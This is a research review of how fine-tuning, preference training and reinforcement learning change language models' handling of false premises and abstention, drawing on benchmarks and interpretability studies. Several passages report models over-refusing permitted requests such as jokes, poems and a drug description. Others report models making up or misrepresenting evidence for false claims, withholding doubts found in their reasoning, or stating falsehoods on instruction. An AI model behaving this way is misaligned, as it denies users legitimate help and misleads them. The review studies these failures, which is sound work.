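After standard SFT, the model rejected 56.6 per cent of the false premises in FalseQA. Recall Rewrite raised this to 64.1 per cent, but the precision of the rejections fell from 83.1 to 74.0 per cent. Since the test had equal numbers of false and sound premises, these figures imply that refusals of sound questions roughly doubled, from 11.5 to 22.5 per cent. Recall Rewrite therefore added more wrong refusals (11 per 100 sound questions) than correct rejections (7.5 per 100 false premises).

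Becker and colleagues emphasise the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Recall Rewrite improved it on all three parts of UnknownBench, including a rise from 67.4 to 68.7 on FalseQA. However, the measure heavily rewards refusing. A model that refused every question in a balanced test would have an F1 score of 66.7, from a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent.

A measure from signal-detection theory separates the ability to tell questions apart from the willingness to refuse. It treats the model as if it gave each question a level of suspicion and refused whenever this passed a cut-off:

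d′ = z(share of false premises refused) − z(share of sound questions refused)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of question apart has a d′ of 0. If training only lowers the cut-off, the model refuses more of both kinds but d′ stays the same. The table applies this measure to the precision and recall that Becker and colleagues report.

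| Test and training | Unanswerable questions refused | Sound questions refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA, standard SFT | 56.6% | 11.5% | 1.37 |
| FalseQA, Recall Rewrite | 64.1% | 22.5% | 1.12 |
| NEC, standard SFT | 43.9% | 11.7% | 1.04 |
| NEC, Recall Rewrite | 66.3% | 26.6% | 1.05 |
| RefuNQ, standard SFT | 50.7% | 24.2% | 0.72 |
| RefuNQ, Recall Rewrite | 79.1% | 47.3% | 0.88 |

On FalseQA, the model became worse at telling questions with false premises from those with true ones. On NEC it refused more but was no better at detecting invented things, and on RefuNQ its detection improved a little. The calculation assumes that the model's suspicion of questions follows a normal curve, and each result comes from a single trained model, so small differences may mean nothing. Still, a greater readiness to refuse explains the FalseQA result much better than a new ability to recognise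 false premises does.

The extra refusals still depended on some information about the questions, though probably information the model had already been using. If the standard model had reached 64.1 per cent by refusing more questions at random, it would have refused about 27 per cent of the sound ones instead of 22.5.

The refusals in the training data help explain this, because they all use the sentence "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information", which does not mention any error in the question. A model that gave this reply to "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" would pass the test without correcting the premise.

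Some of these refusals were also mistakes. In one conversation, a user says that all pizzas are food and that they have eaten no food today, then asks whether they have eaten any pizza. The human answer was "No", with a short explanation. The rewriting model replaced it with a refusal, although the method had removed no claims from the answer. Seven of the 302 refusals were like this, and nearly a third replaced answers containing code. The trained model refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. It also declined to describe the blood thinner Lovenox, about which the standard model had made 21 claims, all correct.

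HypoTermInstruct gives better evidence of recognition, at least for Gemma. None of the invented terms in the test appeared in training, so memorising names would not have helped the models. The test questions also came from two held-out topics, technology and social media. On questions about real terms, direct refusals rose by 0.1 to 1.8 points, while replies that ignored the terms fell by 1.7 to 5.2 points. A model that simply refused more often would not show this pattern.

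Some of Gemma's gain may still come from learning the format. One model wrote both the training and test questions, under the same instructions. A reply has to mention both terms to pass, and Gemma's replies to these questions became 42 to 49 per cent longer. Gemma may have learned to discuss each term in turn, which would raise its score without making it better at spotting invented terms. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel did not test their models on false claims about familiar things, such as the date of Montaigne's death or the founder of Google.

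The best evidence that SFT can improve recognition of false premises is still the 2023 experiment with MACAW. By the same calculation, MACAW's d′ on FalseQA rose from roughly 1 before training to 2.2 after training with data replay. The first figure is very approximate because it rests on 100 question pairs that Hu and colleagues checked by hand. MACAW learned from examples that paired a false premise with a nearly identical sound one, so refusing everything would have increased its loss. Recall Rewrite provides no such pairs. But the same 20 annotators wrote MACAW's training and test questions, so part of its success could come from learning the kinds of error they tended to invent.

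## Evidence from inside the model

The MACAW experiment suggests that a model can accept a false premise even when it has the knowledge to reject it. Researchers have tested this more directly by rewording questions, and by measuring and altering activity inside models.

### Facts the models could recall

Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, tested two chat versions of Llama 2. They asked each model direct questions about films and prizes, and kept only the facts it got right. They then changed one detail of each fact and wrote questions with the false detail as a premise. For example, Albert Einstein won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics, so they might ask why he won the 1920 prize.

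The 13-billion-parameter model gave the true detail in 24.3 per cent of its answers to 4,004 such questions about films, and in 4.8 per cent of its answers about prizes. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 46.5 and 14.4 per cent. The models scored perfectly on the direct questions because of how the researchers chose the facts, but that score does rule out missing knowledge as the cause of the errors.

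The scoring was strict enough that a reply denying the 1920 prize without mentioning 1921 would have counted as a failure, so the models may have accepted fewer false premises than the scores suggest. Scores also varied greatly with wording. On the film questions, the larger model scored 52.1 per cent with one template and 0.8 per cent with another. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

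*DecoPrompt* has a similar example in which the product itself is fictional. When Xu and Ma asked the larger Llama 2 chat model who invented the "ZeroGravity Boot", it replied that there was no such thing. But when they introduced the made-up Alexander Whitley as the boot's inventor and asked for more information, the model described him as a renowned inventor. When they changed the introduction slightly, the model replied that it had no record of this. The model's knowledge was the same each time, so the wording must have affected whether it used that knowledge.

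Xu and Ma gave each model 1,000 prompts like this, based on descriptions that model had identified as false when asked directly. Llama 2 chat accepted 7.3 per cent of them at 7 billion parameters and 14.7 per cent at 13 billion. Vicuna accepted 68.0 and 38.1 per cent at the same sizes.

### The attention heads behind the errors

Each of a model's attention layers contains several separate units called heads. Yuan and colleagues looked for heads that let the false detail interfere with the true one. After each question they added an unfinished sentence that the true detail would complete, and ran the model three times:

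- The first run used the original question, and the researchers recorded the output of every head.
- The second run used a copy of the question with a placeholder such as "XX" instead of the false detail.
- The third run used the original question again, but one head received its output from the second run while the others kept their output from the first.

If the true detail became more likely in the third run, that head was contributing to the interference. A few heads, mostly in the first half of the smaller model's layers, had a much larger effect than the rest.

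The researchers then set the output of these heads to zero at the position of the false detail. They did this to 5 heads in the smaller model and 15 or 20 in the larger one, roughly 1 per cent of the total. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the true detail.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, films | 46.5 | 77.7 | 46.2 |
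| 13B, films | 24.3 | 59.0 | 23.9 |
| 7B, prizes | 14.4 | 38.6 | – |
| 13B, prizes | 4.8 | 24.3 | – |

Switching off random heads made almost no difference, so the choice of heads mattered. Switching off the heads identified on the prize questions also improved the answers about films, which suggests that these heads are not specific to one subject.

This is good evidence that the models still had access to the true fact, but weaker evidence that they had detected a conflict. Switching off heads at the false detail may only hide part of that detail, leaving the model to answer from memory. The method also requires someone to know in advance which words are false, so it could not protect an ordinary user. Since Yuan and colleagues studied only finished chat models, their results do not show whether fine-tuning changed how these heads work.

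### Features that mark a name as familiar

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal signal that a model does not recognise a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that split a model's internal activity into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is a direction in the model's activity, and researchers infer what it represents from the text that activates it.

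Researchers asked the base versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some internal features were active almost exclusively on known names, and others on unknown ones, across all four categories. For example, "Yellow Submarine" activated a "known" feature, while the invented song "Turquoise Submarine" activated an "unknown" one. The researchers found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

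They then tested whether these features affect refusals in the chat version of the model. To turn a feature up, they added its direction to the model's activity:

new activity = old activity + α × feature direction

Here α sets the strength of the change. On 100 questions about unknown names, the changes had these effects on the 2-billion-parameter chat model:

- Turning up the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every question.
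- Turning up the "known" feature made refusals slightly less common. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player, but with this change it invented an answer.
- Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights made refusals much less common.

Turning up the "unknown" feature also made the model refuse to answer a question about a famous player. The feature can therefore cause a refusal even when the model knows the answer.

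The features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, but adjusting them changed whether the chat model refused to answer. Gemma's developers had included fine-tuning examples that encourage the model to admit when it lacks information. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reused a signal the base model already had. That seems the most likely explanation, although their adjustments were large, about twice the size of the model's normal activity. The effects were also weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama.

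The same features also affect how a model recalls facts. Attention heads that retrieve facts about a name attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and turning up the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for known names. Dang and colleagues saw a similar loss of attention after fine-tuning on unknown facts.

### "Can't answer" features in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a more interpretable approximation of the model, used it to trace how features influence one another, and checked the results by changing features in the model itself.

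One test asked about a person the model had no information about. The model completed the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure. The user's question activated a group of "can't answer" features, which are also active when the assistant corrects a user's premise.

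These features seem to be on by default whenever the text is a conversation between a user and the assistant. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the default features and allow the model to reply "Basketball". When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features for the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport. When they turned those features down for the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

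Contrary to expectation, turning up the features for unknown names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the other changes worked only when they were very strong. Lindsey and colleagues therefore think they have found only part of the mechanism. They also say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes.

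The mechanism may explain some invented attributions. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real paper that Karpathy did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised Karpathy's name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

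Recognising a name is different from knowing the answer, and neither guarantees that the premise is true. The name in the Montaigne question would probably activate the "known answer" features and suppress the "can't answer" ones, even though the essay does not exist. The researchers did not test a question like this.

The role the assistant plays can also affect whether it claims not to know something. In a preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the same model, playing a preschool child, answered that it did not know the square root of 27, which it normally gives correctly. The role had increased the activity of features for "I don't know", so these features reflect the role as well as the model's knowledge.

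Lindsey and colleagues attribute the default refusal to fine-tuning, which makes sense because the refusal depends on the conversation format. But they tested plain text, without that format, on the finished model rather than on a base model. The Gemma experiments are better evidence that the familiarity signal existed before fine-tuning.

### Answer confidence and hidden states

A model's confidence in its answer might also reveal a false premise. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) compared confidence with probes of the hidden states, the internal activity a model computes while reading a question. Five instruction-tuned models answered questions from SelfAware, a dataset that includes answerable questions and questions with no definite answer.

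The values in the table are AUROCs. For answerability, this is the chance that the method rates a random unanswerable question as more suspicious than a random answerable one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. "Correctness" means separating right from wrong answers to the answerable questions.

| Model | Confidence, correctness | Confidence, answerability | Hidden states, correctness | Hidden states, answerability |
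|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

In most of the models, confidence predicted fairly well whether an answer was correct but poorly whether the question had an answer. The hidden states showed the reverse pattern clearly only in the two smallest models. In the three larger models, they predicted correctness at least as well as confidence did.

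The near-perfect scores for answerability are misleading, because SelfAware's unanswerable questions differ from the answerable ones in vocabulary and subject. A classifier using only the words of the question scored 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on 1,000 forum questions from CREPE, half of which contain false presuppositions. The word-based classifier scored only 0.59 on these.

On CREPE, the models' confidence barely distinguished false-premise questions from sound ones, with scores from 0.50 to 0.58. Probes of the hidden states scored 0.69 to 0.73, and a simpler way of reading the same states scored 0.74 to 0.78. When asked directly whether the premise was sound, four models scored 0.64 to 0.67, while Qwen2.5 3B, which approved nearly every premise, scored 0.43. The models therefore had some information about false premises that their answers did not reflect, but it was far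 from complete. Given pairs of one sound and one false-premise question, a probe scoring 0.7 would rank the sound question as more suspicious in three of every ten.

Confidence worked much better for invented names. When Gemma 2 2B answered questions about real and made-up countries, its confidence separated the two with a score of 0.90. This fits the findings on familiar names, since a made-up country is unfamiliar to the model, while many false presuppositions concern things it knows well.

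### Using the signal to correct premises

Wagner also tested whether the information in the hidden states could help a model correct its users. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B answered 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones. In some prompts Wagner asked only for an answer, and in others told the model to point out any false assumption. The table shows the percentages of false and sound premises that the models disputed.

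| Questions with the instruction to check | Llama, false | Llama, sound | Qwen, false | Qwen, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 74 | 57 | 76 | 78 |
| A random 35% | 26 | 20 | 27 | 27 |
| The 35% the probe found most suspicious | 42 | 14 | 41 | 16 |

The instruction alone mostly made the models dispute more questions, with both true and false premises. Llama, for example, denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. Using the probe to select which questions to check raised d′, a measure of how well the models told the two kinds of question apart, from about 0.5 to 0.9 for Llama and from about −0.1 to 0.8 for Qwen. However, the models also disputed fewer false premises overall.

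Llama's precision rose from 56 to 75 per cent, less than the tripling Wagner describes. If false premises were as common as in CREPE as a whole, it would rise from about 30 to 50 per cent. Even when Llama explicitly disputed a false premise, an automatic check found that its correction agreed with the reference only 53 per cent of the time, though the check may have missed some correct answers that were worded differently.

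### What a probe can miss or misread

A successful probe shows that a model's activity contains some information, but the model may not use it. For example, in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), which studied a different task, a probe identified the right answer on 73.9 per cent of the trials where the model had given a wrong one. There were about 50 possible answers, so guessing would have been right about 2 per cent of the time.

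Changing a model's internal activity is a stronger test than only observing it, because it shows whether the output depends on that activity. Ferrando's and Lindsey's experiments did this, but Wagner's did not. But a very strong change may cause behaviour that the model's normal activity would not produce.

A probe can also detect something other than what its name suggests. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. They divided the wrong answers of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B into two groups based on how much the model's predictions changed when they blocked attention to the person or thing in the question.

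If the change was large, the error was "associated", meaning it came from something the model had learned about the subject. For example, a model might say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because his name and the city often appear together. If the change was small, the answer was closer to a generic guess.

Five methods detected Llama's generic guesses well, with AUROC scores of 0.86 to 0.93. They scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated errors, because the model's activity during these errors was similar to its activity when recalling a true fact. Associated errors were more common for popular subjects: they made up 14 per cent of answers about the most popular subjects and 1 per cent of answers about the least popular.

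This difference affects what SFT can teach. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama to refuse questions that had led to generic guesses, and another to refuse questions that had led to associated errors. They also trained both copies to keep their correct answers. On new questions of the kind each had been trained to refuse, the first copy refused 82 per cent and the second only 33 per cent. The first also refused 29.5 per cent of questions that the original model had answered correctly.

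All these questions had true answers, so the study does not measure how models handle false premises. But if a model made up an essay and attributed it to Montaigne, that would probably be an associated error, and so hard to train away, because the model would base the title on what it had learned about a famous author.

### What changes during fine-tuning

Few studies have compared the internals of a base model with those of a version that has had only SFT. Du, Li and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), and also tested the finished assistants. They used simple true and false statements, such as ones that place a city in the right or wrong country. To locate the model's knowledge, they copied activations from a true statement into the processing of a false one and checked whether the model became more likely to judge the false statement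 true.

The important locations were almost the same before and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For Llama, the correlations between the base and SFT versions ranged from 0.979 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements. The internal direction that separates true from false statements also stayed similar. Copying activity from the base models into the trained ones nearly always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed, which suggests that training kept the old representations and added new ones.

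The direction for refusing harmful requests did change, but that is a different behaviour from admitting ignorance or correcting a premise. Du and colleagues also looked at "entropy neurons", which adjust how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. These were largely the same in the base and trained models, so they do not explain the loss of calibration after training.

These results suggest that ordinary SFT leaves most of the mechanisms for storing and judging facts intact, but some kinds of training may be more disruptive. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that standard training on new facts does not update a model's sense of what it knows and can severely interfere with it. To limit this, the paper proposes keeping the model's own response and training only on a correction to the part that answers the question. Representations also shifted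 in Kaplan and colleagues' forgetting experiments, whereas the demonstrations in HypoTermInstruct made invented terms easier to detect inside the models.

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may make better use of the information they encode. None of these studies compared both the answers and the internal signals of a base model and its SFT version on the same false-premise questions. If SFT made a model accept more false premises but a probe still detected them equally well, the model would have stopped using information it still encoded. If the probe also became less accurate, SFT would probably have weakened the signal itself.

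## False premises after preference training and reinforcement learning

Most assistants in use went through preference training and reinforcement learning after SFT, and either stage could preserve or change what SFT did. The open model families Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 have public versions from each stage, so researchers can test the stages separately. In both families, preference training made the models abstain more often, while reinforcement learning changed little. But researchers who used only maths problems for reinforcement learning found that it sharply reduced abstention.

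### Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, stage by stage

Becker and colleagues tested three official versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 the same way they tested their own models, using biographies of 500 people and the WildHalu questions about 500 real things.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Biographies refused | Biography claims supported | Supported claims in biographies | WildHalu questions refused | WildHalu claims supported |
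|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9 | 30.7% | 4,638 | 7 | 77.9% |
| After preference training | 200 | 45.7% | 5,230 | 25 | 76.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 229 | 51.8% | 4,860 | 29 | 78.5% |

Preference training accounts for 191 of the 220 extra refusals. The final model wrote 220 fewer biographies than the SFT version but made slightly more supported claims, so users lost little from the refusals. The percentages imply that unsupported claims fell from about 10,500 to 4,500. The extra refusals seem to be mostly for people the model would have described incorrectly.

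The model improved less on the biographies it still wrote. Each biography contained about 21 unsupported claims after SFT, 21 after preference training and 17 after reinforcement learning. On WildHalu, where the model rarely refused, the share of supported claims hardly changed at any stage.

All 500 people are real and have Wikipedia pages, so these prompts contain no false premises. The comparison also leaves out the base model, so it does not show whether SFT initially made Olmo 3 worse. Better scores are also possible without later training. Recall Rewrite, using only SFT on the same base model, reached 82.7 per cent on WildHalu, above all three official versions, though its 47.3 per cent on biographies was below the final version's score. Becker and colleagues did not test whether combining Recall Rewrite with later training works better than either alone.

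Kirichenko and colleagues included the base models when they ran AbstentionBench on Tülu 3, which is built from Llama 3.1. The table shows how often each version abstained on unanswerable questions and how often its answers to other questions were correct, both as percentages averaged over datasets.

| Version | 8B, abstained | 8B, correct | 70B, abstained | 70B, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44 | 42 | 49 | 50 |
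| After SFT | 43 | 65 | 57 | 70 |
| After preference training | 53 | 74 | 67 | 79 |
| After reinforcement learning | 51 | 75 | 66 | 79 |

SFT left the smaller model's average abstention score almost unchanged and raised the larger one's by 8 points. Abstention tended to improve through SFT and preference training on most kinds of question, but it fell sharply during SFT on questions that lacked necessary details. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few such questions.

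Conversely, training on similar material may explain some of the gains. Tülu 3's training data include part of CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply carry out, some of which rest on false premises. AbstentionBench uses other questions from the same collection.

Kirichenko and colleagues say the final stage, which rewarded correct maths and checkable instruction-following, harmed abstention. But abstention fell by only 1 or 2 points, and refusals in Olmo 3 rose slightly at the same stage. Neither result suggests that reinforcement learning had a large effect in these two model families.

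### Reinforcement learning on maths problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, ran reinforcement finetuning themselves to isolate its effect. They trained two base models and two instruction-tuned models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Each prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0.

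The researchers then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. On maths word problems, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B refused 30 per cent before the training and 8 per cent after it. The other models also refused less, and most of the final rates were close to zero. The abstract gives reductions of more than 80 per cent, but these are relative to average refusal rates that started low, at roughly 20 per cent or below.

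To repair the damage, Shi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" as the answer to those. OpenAI's o3-mini model wrote the unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a necessary condition or making two conditions conflict. The table compares the results of ordinary reinforcement learning with those of training on the mixed problems, in per cent.

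| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | School maths correct | Competition maths correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, base | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |

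The smallest model barely changed on word problems until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30 per cent. The other models changed a great deal, even on factual questions, which the training did not include. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge.

The tests don't fully support that conclusion, because every answerable question in them was a maths problem. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to everything except solvable maths problems would have done just as well on the factual questions. The factual questions came from SelfAware, and Wagner showed that its unanswerable questions are easy to spot from their vocabulary.

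The scoring also recognised only the exact phrase "I don't know". An answer that explained why two conditions conflict, without using the phrase, would have received no reward in training and counted as a failure in the test.

### How the reward can push either way

The maths-only result is what one would expect from a reward that gives nothing for abstaining, since any guess might be right. Adding unanswerable problems changes the calculation. Let q be the probability that a problem has no answer, as far as the model can tell, and let a be its chance of solving the problem if there is one. "I don't know" then earns q on average, and answering earns (1 − q)a. Abstaining is better when

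q > a / (1 + a)

The model should abstain on an easy problem with a = 0.9 only if q is above 47 per cent, but on a hard one with a = 0.1 it should abstain if q is above just 9 per cent. The reward therefore encourages a model to abstain on hard problems even when q is low, which may be why three of the four models lost more accuracy on competition maths than on school maths.

The share of unanswerable problems in the training data also matters. A model that could not recognise such problems would have to use their overall frequency as q. If they made up a tenth of the data, the model would do best to abstain only on problems it had less than about an 11 per cent chance of solving. If they made up half, it would do best to abstain on everything, because a / (1 + a) is never more than one half. Real models can recognise some unanswerable problems, so the effect is milder. When Shi and colleagues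 raised the share to 50 per cent, Llama's average accuracy on answerable problems was about 25 per cent, compared with 36 per cent when the training data had no unanswerable problems.

In preference training, the reward depends on which answer the judge prefers rather than on a fixed rule. Suppose one reply gives a detailed but invented biography and another admits to having no information about the person. The judge will choose the admission if they check the facts, but may choose the biography if they value detail. If Olmo 3's preference data favoured such admissions, that could explain its rise in refusals, but Becker and colleagues did not examine the cause.

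### Models trained to reason

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer, with the instruction-tuned models they came from. The rate of abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 66 to 46 per cent when Llama 3.3 70B was trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, and from 71 to 43 per cent when Qwen2.5 32B was trained to make s1.1. The average fall was 24 percentage points, which the paper reports as "24%".

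These results are better evidence about SFT than about reinforcement learning, because both models learned to reason through SFT on a stronger model's worked solutions, which nearly always end in an answer. OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, abstained on 66 per cent of unanswerable questions, compared with 69 per cent for the company's GPT-4o. The two models may differ in many other ways, but o1's score suggests that a reasoning model doesn't necessarily abstain much less than one that isn't trained to reason.

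The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can recognise internally that a problem has no solution but still fail to abstain. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, the model solved more maths and science problems, but its abstention stayed level or got worse. A system prompt that told models to question incorrect assumptions increased abstention without making unjustified abstentions much more common.

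### Stronger and weaker presuppositions

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* deals more directly with false premises. The researchers took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, and turned each one into five requests. One false claim is that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile, when it is actually to the west. The requests become steadily more insistent:

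- **Neutral:** the user asks whether the claim is true.
- **Mild:** the user has heard that it is true and wants to know more.
- **Firm:** the user calls it widely accepted and asks for further evidence.
- **Writing request:** the user mentions credible sources and asks for help with an article confirming it.
- **Writing demand:** the user orders a comprehensive report confirming it.

Another language model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. The table shows the percentage of replies that disagreed with false claims, first with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, then with reasoning on or at medium.

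| Model | Neutral | Mild | Firm | Writing request | Writing demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72.7 → 78.8 | 59.4 → 68.7 | 47.9 → 63.4 | 30.0 → 50.2 | 15.5 → 29.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.7 → 80.0 | 59.3 → 71.4 | 61.7 → 69.5 | 41.4 → 59.8 | 36.5 → 55.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 73.2 → 78.9 | 64.4 → 70.5 | 65.1 → 67.9 | 49.1 → 61.3 | 46.5 → 52.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2 → 79.2 | 68.3 → 71.1 | 63.2 → 66.7 | 51.3 → 61.4 | 54.3 → 63.3 |

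Every model disputed fewer false claims when the user took them for granted. The writing requests lowered the scores further, but they also ask for a one-sided text, so some of that drop may come from following the instruction rather than accepting the claim. The drop from neutral to firm wording better isolates the presupposition's effect. With reasoning on, this drop ranged from 10.5 points for Qwen 3 8B to 15.4 for GPT-OSS. The models could reject most of these claims when asked neutrally, so missing knowledge cannot explain the whole problem.

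Reasoning helped in nearly every case, and usually more when the wording was stronger. Some of this improvement may reflect a greater readiness to disagree. Averaged over the five wordings, reasoning raised Qwen 3 8B's accuracy on false claims from 54.7 to 67.2 per cent but lowered its accuracy on true ones from 76.8 to 69.8 per cent. GPT-OSS improved on both, from 45.1 to 58.1 per cent on false claims and from 64.2 to 75.1 per cent on true ones. Its gain may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers turned its reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning section, a format the model may not handle well.

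These gains are compatible with the AbstentionBench results. Kirichenko and colleagues compared models before and after reasoning training, whereas this study switched reasoning on and off within the same model. Reasoning training could make a model less likely to abstain overall, even if the model still answers better when it reasons first.

The researchers also read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim despite reasoning. In 57 per cent, the model expressed some uncertainty in its reasoning. In most of those cases, it then made small errors while gathering evidence and based a confident conclusion on them. The models left out or misrepresented contrary evidence in 43 per cent of the replies and made up evidence in about 12 per cent. Nearly all the made-up evidence appeared in responses to the two kinds of writing request. A user who asks for citations to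 support a false claim may therefore be especially likely to receive invented ones.

### Developers' tests of finished assistants

Some developers now test how their own models handle false premises. Anthropic did so in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an April report on the model's abilities and risks. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card's results, Mythos Preview scored 80.0 per cent for rejecting false premises, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.0 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56.7 per cent. Anthropic also reported 77.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The company had made the test harder, so scores in earlier cards are not comparable.

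Even the best of these models missed about one false premise in five. Mythos Preview scored much higher, 95.4 per cent, on MASK, which tests whether pressure can make a model assert something it believes is false. The tests may differ in difficulty, but a model that rarely lies under pressure can still overlook a false premise.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has sections on factual hallucinations and MASK but none on false premises. When answering factual questions from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, so newer models do not become steadily more cautious. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. It was also more willing than recent Claude models to state a falsehood when a system prompt told it to, if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless.

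None of these figures can isolate the effect of SFT, because Anthropic tests the final version of a model unless it says otherwise.
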